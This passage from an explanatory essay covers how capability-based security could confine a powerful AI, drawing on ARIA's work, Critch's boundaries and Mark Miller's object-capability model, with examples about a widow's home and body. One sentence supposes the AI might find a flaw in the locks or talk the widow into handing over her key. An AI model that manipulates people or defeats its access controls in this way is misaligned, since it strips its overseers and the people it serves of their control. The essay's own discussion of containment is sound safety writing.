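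The page doesn't mention boundaries around people, but part of the first duty has survived. Ammann wants the toolkit to be able to express an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome *relative to doing nothing*, which has the same form as Dalrymple's test for piercing. Critch's original list of boundaries also included a firewall, along with cell membranes and skin. ARIA may well end up with a proof that nothing gets through a boundary, but engineers will have built that boundary around a computer, knowing from the start what was inside.

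The change of direction also makes an overprotective guardian less likely, since there is no longer a single guardian. It leaves open who writes the specifications. Ammann wants them to match what the affected public would endorse after careful thought, and ARIA has funded separate work on how to find that out.

### Locks instead of a guardian

A programme that hardens power grids against attack has moved towards an older way of thinking about safety. In the thread about piercing, a commenter replying to Dalrymple had asked for membranes to be used to help protect people against *anyone* who violated them, not only to keep one AI well behaved. Another wanted technology that makes membranes better at defending themselves. Mark Miller, a computer scientist and senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, has worked on this for computers. Lakin, describing Miller's view at second hand, understands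 him to think that AI safety is fundamentally a problem of gross power imbalance and has little to do with AI as such. On this view, threats will always exist, and safety comes from good security.

Miller's method is the *object-capability model*. On an ordinary computer, a card game usually runs with all your permissions, so it could read your letters and delete your photographs. In a capability system, a program can use something only if somebody has given it a reference, a kind of key that it can't forge. The card game gets keys to its own window and its high-score file, but it can't touch your letters because it has no way to refer to them. You can also give out a key that allows reading but not writing, or one that you can cancel later.

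Suppose a superior mind came to mend the widow's roof and was given a key that opened the garden gate and the attic hatch until six o'clock. Her bank, her post and her medicine cabinet would need other keys, which it wouldn't have. The mind would have a limited scope of work, like Critch's electrician, but the locks would enforce it, so its restraint wouldn't depend on its motives. Nobody would have to add up violations across the town either.

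Security also gives weak defenders one advantage over strong attackers. Each bit added to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the defender. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. An attacker who is cleverer than the defender would need just as long, unless they found a flaw in the mathematics or the equipment.

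It might find one, or it might talk her into handing over the key. Her body also has no capability system. Her lungs take in whatever is in the air, and a virus can enter her cells without a key. Computers can have good boundaries because people design their inner workings. The equivalents for the widow's body are masks, filtered air, vaccines and clean pipes, and she would depend on other people for most of them. The imbalance of power that Miller worries about is therefore also an obstacle to his remedy, since the stronger party may control the production of the protections she needs.

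Strong locks can be overprotective by shutting out the owner. If nobody can enter without the widow's key, she can't get in when she misplaces it, and paramedics can't reach her if she has a stroke. The usual remedy in cryptography is to split a spare key into, for example, five shares, so that any three holders can rebuild it together but any two cannot. Naming five holders may be hard for the widow, who hasn't spoken to her sister in ten years.
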